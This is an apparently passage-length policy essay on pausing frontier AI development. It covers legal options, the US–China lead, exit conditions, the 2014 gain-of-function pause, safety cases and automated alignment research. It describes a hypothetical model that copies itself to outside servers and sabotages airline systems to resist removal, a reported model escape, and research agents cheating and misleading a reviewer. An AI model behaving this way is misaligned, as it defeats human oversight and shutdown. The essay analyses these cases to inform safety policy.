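*How to pace the US frontier* has the least finished wording but the most detailed options. Five people at AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" writing it after employees of the leading companies published their letter. The paper's first step is a temporary ban on improving models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

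A second option would let companies resume training, but they might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. They would then have little reason to include valuable discoveries in that share, because rivals could read them.

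The authors offer a third option as an alternative to the second: restricting the use of AI to build better AI. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Their ideal is a fourth option, a legal ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. Independent assessors would enforce it. Even that ceiling would permit about 11% risk over a year. The authors admit that risk estimates are subjective, which makes this option the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

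Amodei published his five principles on 30 November as "an early outline" of a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a power to pace frontier development. UA.News reports that under the speed limit, companies would initially have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Under the last principle, the agency would block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

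The length of the wait greatly affects how long each model can work on its successor. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days (an invented figure), Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would leave each model 106 days for that work. A 60-day wait would leave 60 days, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. With a nine-month wait, the company would finish the next two models before the first could help develop any. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks Amodei's waits are too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically.

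OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely options for the next piece of text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can monitor the model.

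Monitoring is a sensible place to start, since OpenAI's Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. But Altman and Brockman give no number for any threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so they would first have to agree on a common test.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, has gone furthest in drafting such proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full example treaty. According to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs above 10²² and get them approved. Sixteen H100 chips could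 perform 10²² operations in about 18 days, so the treaty would apply to many university projects. A talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, covers possible responses to violators, including sanctions and the destruction of their infrastructure.

MIRI's researchers admit that their treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. The treaty largely meets Chatham House's first condition because its obligations are already written down, but it doesn't meet the third because no existing body could enforce them.

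The AI Futures Project offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, AI research becomes transparent and many countries get close to the frontier, so that no state can suddenly turn a large group of chips into a secret superintelligence project.

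Plan A asks so much of governments that it would be very hard to adopt in the weeks after an incident, though it could show where a smaller first agreement should lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although many of the systems for checking them do not exist. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that each superpower would gain a simple way to cripple the other's economy. Leaders might refuse to exchange a vague danger from AI for such a definite one.

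### One proposal, from the first week to the third month

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and uses it internally to help build the next one. On 1 March, staff discover that the model has copied itself to rented servers. When they try to remove the copies, the model disables the booking systems of several airlines for two days. The president decides to apply Amodei's principles, none of which Congress has yet passed.

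In the first week, officials want to stop all internal use of the model and of similar models at rival companies. The company at fault would probably agree, but its rivals might not, and the government may lack the power to force them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post points out that no existing US statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. A president could try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court recently ruled 6–3 that this law does not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. The Defense Production Act lets presidents allocate resources for national defence, but nobody has used it to slow a technology.

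The post claims that the government could require companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation". That may be correct in practical terms, because telling companies to serve customers is simple. But if a court suspended the order, the simplest measure would fail along with the complicated ones.

For the rest of March, Congress drafts a law and must decide whom it covers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, although today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If an H100 costs $2 per hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a fairly small company could afford.

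Any such number soon goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, as the United States already does in finance and insurance. In the example, this would let Congress avoid the argument about operations and cover every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research.

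Congress would still have to define a "significantly more capable" model. Otherwise, a company could release a series of models that each improve only slightly. The exception for safety work needs limits too, because a tool that finds errors in training can make the next model both safer and more capable.

Even if Congress resolved all this remarkably fast and the president signed the law on 15 April, the speed limit would not apply to the model that caused the incident if the wait ran from the end of training, as Anthropic's own 14-day wait does. The 90 days would have ended on 1 April. The drafters could prevent this with a clause that restarts the wait after a serious incident, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

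In May, the third month, the agency has the power to block models but too few people to use it. It has to hire staff, license evaluators and set thresholds. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process, which protects companies from arbitrary orders but also lets them delay legitimate ones. By now airlines are running normally, and the company says it has fixed the fault.

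If Congress had passed a dormant emergency power in 2026, the agency could have acted in the first week. The law would need to name the agency and the companies it covers, define the triggering incident, set a time limit, and provide for court review soon after the order. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends a similar "if-then" design. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and would push companies to move resources elsewhere once they crossed a threshold.

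### Would a national slowdown give China the lead?

A law that binds only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue, but they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data once it is cheaper, or use methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work in these ways.

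The estimate of the current gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average of about seven months between public releases. ChinaTalk estimates that the real gap is about two months larger, because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer.

IFP calculated the higher figure. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation erases half of that lead, but the evidence is scarce and includes experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported.

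If this is right, a moderate slowdown would shorten the American lead by less than people tend to assume. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power accounts for a little over three months of the lead. American developers that halved the computing power they spend on improving models would eventually lose about three months of their lead.

If companies now spend half their computing power on improving models (an invented share), a severe limit of 5% would be a tenfold cut and would set them back about 11 months. That delay would use up most of the American lead, even before counting what Chinese developers gain by copying. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, which seems more convincing for moderate limits than for this one.

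The figure of 13 to 14 months is an estimate of how far behind China would be if it had never been able to follow the United States, not of how long the United States could stop without losing its lead. If American progress stopped tomorrow and Chinese progress continued at its present speed, China would catch up in 6 to 7 months. It might take longer without new American models to learn from, but nobody knows how much.

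Critics doubt that China depends on American work this heavily. Hot Air points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from November that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also points to a plan by 33 Chinese researchers for AI that improves its own successors. Some also argue that Chinese developers make better use of each chip. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, and that Chinese efficiency gains spread to American companies too.

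Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences against copying have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If American defences like these worked, China would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would slow China less. Someone who favours both a slowdown and measures against copying therefore can't count the full benefit of each.

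So the objection is weak against a 90-day wait but strong against a unilateral stop of a year or more. MIRI's treaty and Plan A avoid part of the problem by also binding China, but China would have to agree. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports while negotiating, which makes that suspicion easier to understand.

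### Capture and badly aimed laws

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than new competitors can. Hot Air goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates effectively control the outside auditors. It offers little evidence for this, but few people outside the frontier companies and the organisations close to them have the expertise to audit AI. Government inspectors with their own training and budget would be a better answer than denying the problem.

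Other critics fear rules that are too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers. thezvi expects that companies can game risk reports, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law alongside the one it actually uses. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported contained none of the essay's proposals. After the draft leaked, one of the company's top lobbyists promised to revise it.

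According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture because real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and largely distrust the industry. An incident would weaken this argument, because legislators would have less time to read a bill and companies employ many of the people who could draft one at short notice. Publishing bills early gives opponents time to find any clause that exempts the models of a company backing the bill.

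An emergency law can also miss the danger altogether. Fist, Khan and colleagues worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a political backlash could produce broad bans on new data centres. In the airline example, such a ban would not stop the company from using the escaped model on the chips it already had. Customers would pay more for AI, and smaller developers without their own data centres might suffer most.

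Fist and colleagues want rules that target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. They say their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation. Even with preparation, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the risk of bad regulation. An expiry date would limit the damage from a badly aimed law, but companies would then know how long they had to wait before going back to what they were doing.

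## What would have to be shown before development resumes?

If a halt has only an expiry date, companies may start again on that date regardless of what anyone has learned by then. A halt with neither a date nor an exit condition could end when the public loses interest, even if researchers understand the danger no better than before. It could also outlast the danger by decades, because no official wants to be blamed for lifting it too soon. Both possibilities make a halt harder to agree on, since a government that expects large benefits from AI will want to know when it can have them.

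Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to resume development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty because it had succeeded. Their exit provisions mostly cover how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke imagines a treaty between China and NATO members that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model. Resuming development would mean raising the cap in steps. A good condition for each step would track the real danger, even if companies with money at stake tried to meet it by any means available. Governments would also need to agree on whether developers had met it, and would want to keep some control over their own decisions. Finke gives priority to tracking the danger accurately, assuming that governments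 willing to sign would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

### Ways to end a halt, and ways to game them

The conditions below come from Finke, and so do most of the ways to game them:

| Exit condition | Attraction | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, then a vote on renewal | Nobody can dispute the date | Developers prepare to race on the day it expires, and lobby before the vote |
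| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | States keep control | A government calls an ordinary setback extraordinary |
| No AI incidents for a set period | Easy to observe | Someone who wants the halt to continue stages an incident, or a company hides one |
| A single global AI project | Ends the race between companies | A state whose membership is essential refuses to join |
| Approval by a council of experts | Can weigh many kinds of evidence | Governments appoint experts who will give the answer they want |
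| A technical test | Ties the exit to research | Developers train a system to pass the test |

Withdrawal clauses have the longest history. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea used another in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still don't accept that it has left.

The passing standard for a technical test is easy to set too low, even though such tests look more objective. Finke cites an attempt to build a model that resists misuse. Testers with a financial incentive spent about 3,000 hours on it, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had required only 3,000 hours of testing, this system would have passed.

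An absence of incidents during a halt is weak evidence of safety, because the systems in use are the ones governments already allow, and their behavior is a poor guide to that of the stronger systems developers would build next. In the earlier numerical example, AI was dangerous in 47% of the futures with a halt. Suppose the chance of two years without incidents is 60% if AI is safe and 50% if it is dangerous. These figures are invented, but they are close together because existing models are too weak for the difference to show. Two quiet years would then lower the probability that AI is dangerous only from 47% to about 42%.

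A no-incident rule could also prolong a halt because of misuse, which progress on alignment would not necessarily stop. Finke mentions a database that attributes 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

Finke would therefore postpone the choice. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave sooner with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

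That is a reasonable response to not knowing what safety requires, but it seems to favour whoever wants to resume. If the treaty ends unless its members agree to continue, one government can reject every proposed condition and wait. The cap would also weaken over those five years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run at the cap at the end would achieve what took about 240 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it equally strict.

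### The gain-of-function pause

The United States has paused a line of research and worked out the terms for resuming it afterward. In the summer of 2014, a mistake at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom, and it emerged that a federal laboratory had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with a deadly strain. The National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites these "laboratory biosafety incidents" as the reason for rethinking the risks, although none of the three involved a gain-of-function experiment.

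The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Scientists could still test natural viruses, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The government asked researchers who already had funding, including private funding, to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and exemptions had let ten of them continue.

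The announcement said the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. An advisory board and the National Academies were to finish their work in six months, and officials would then take three months to write the policy, but the process took more than three years.

During that time, NIH commissioned a long risk-benefit analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and an ethics review from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. The National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of the experiments was risky enough to need extra oversight.

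NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A panel would ask, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work as well and whether the laboratory could do the work securely.

The government required a procedure for deciding which experiments to fund, not evidence that laboratories had become less accident-prone. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby criticized the procedure because officials had approved new flu experiments without publishing their reasons. Others had doubted the pause from the start. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* pointed out that scientists did some of the best-known work abroad, including a Dutch team that had created a dangerous flu strain. The Congressional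 Research Service expressed concern that a moratorium might hold back research on treatments.

The pause's one strength was that it continued by default until a policy existed, so it lasted through both the loss of public attention and a change of president. But it cost little to maintain, because it affected only a few laboratories that depended on federal grants. AI companies would lose far more money each month and would press for a policy quickly. If development could resume as soon as any policy existed, a weak one would be enough to end the halt.

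### A safety case instead of a repair

Other dangerous industries put the burden of proof on the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies the idea before deployment. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

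The incident behind that pause, in which a model used a gap in the network settings to reach an outside chatbot, makes the difference from a repair clear. The right-hand column follows the account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and the left-hand one describes what a minimal repair might involve:

| | Repair of the September fault | Safety case for the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Close the gap the model used | Protect the test environment and everything around it in several layers, and keep attacking them to find new gaps |
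| Behaviour | No change | Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test |
| Detection | Watch that route | Catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and stop the run automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time |
| Decision | Engineers confirm the fix | A colleague writes a report attacking the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run |

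The case would also have to stay valid. If someone discovered a weakness that undermined it, the company would pause every run that relied on the case. After a serious incident, researchers would rerun parts of the training to look for the cause, and the company would publish what they found.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the software that scores a model during training should not see the model's written reasoning, because training might otherwise teach the model to hide its thoughts. The newspaper also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

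OpenAI has put some of this into practice. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, and a central system can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers.

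The main weakness is that the people judging the argument work for the company that wants to continue. OpenAI would let auditors check the documents, but its head of safety, its chief scientist and a research leader would hold the vetoes. The voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October have the same weakness. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should confirm that their monitors, logs and shutdown systems work before they restart any agents, and should resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. During a halt, rival governments would be very unlikely to accept the judgment of a company's own executives as proof that the risk is acceptable.

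OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards blocked it. That would matter a great deal for an exit condition, because better containment can reduce successful escapes to zero while the model keeps trying.

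David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way.

### Alignment research during a halt

If an incident suggests that alignment is hard, the value of a halt depends largely on what researchers do during it. Companies under commercial pressure tend to fix whatever blocks the next release. When OpenAI described one internal model's misbehaviour in July, thezvi warned in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a developer who patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

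Work on causes takes longer. One approach is to identify all the concepts a model uses internally, so that researchers can explain why it gives each answer. Finke notes that nobody has yet defined success precisely enough for a treaty to require it. A more ambitious approach would extract the algorithms a network has learned and prove mathematically that they meet a safety requirement, but many developers treat this as impossible in practice. An eleven-day pause is too short to help such projects, and several years might not be enough.

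Researchers also need tests that predict how stronger systems will behave. They could develop these tests on successive generations of existing models. A forecaster would see only what developers knew about one generation, predict how the next would fail, and compare the prediction with what happened.

But the important prediction is about a generation of models nobody has trained, and no one can check it during the halt. This is a good argument for Finke's gradual steps. Developers could predict how a slightly larger model will behave, train it under close supervision, and stop if they were wrong. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before starting its largest one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

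Other work doesn't require a new frontier model. Researchers can audit existing systems, fix their known faults and build better monitors for them, and AI systems may be able to do part of this work.

### What automated researchers can do

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct each failure in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

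Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would give 0.4, whereas their ordinary average is 0.57, and a method that made no improvement on one benchmark would score zero overall. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents.

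On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. However, when agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. An exit condition that relied on a single public test would risk the same result.

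The study also collected ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers covered seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150. If the result holds up, even a short halt could allow very many experiments.

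In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

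Chen and colleagues confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more devious agent might have escaped notice.

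### Failures that nobody has listed

All of this work depended on someone having already described the failure and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would do after a halt.

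OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitors and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. A replay can show that safeguards catch failures that have already happened, but they may miss new failures that look quite different.

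Automating the harder research could make matters worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, argues that much alignment work involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing safety argument with a serious error that neither they nor human reviewers notice. Governments would then lift a halt with more confidence than before because of a flawed argument.

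The hidden benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues tested the same failure that the agents were trying to correct. A harder test would hide one of the ten failures from the agents. They would train a model against the other nine, and other researchers would measure the tenth. Success would still only show improvement on a failure that someone had thought to measure. But researchers could run the test on existing models during a halt. If correcting nine failures did nothing for the tenth, governments would have a strong reason not to accept a list of corrected failures as grounds for resuming development.
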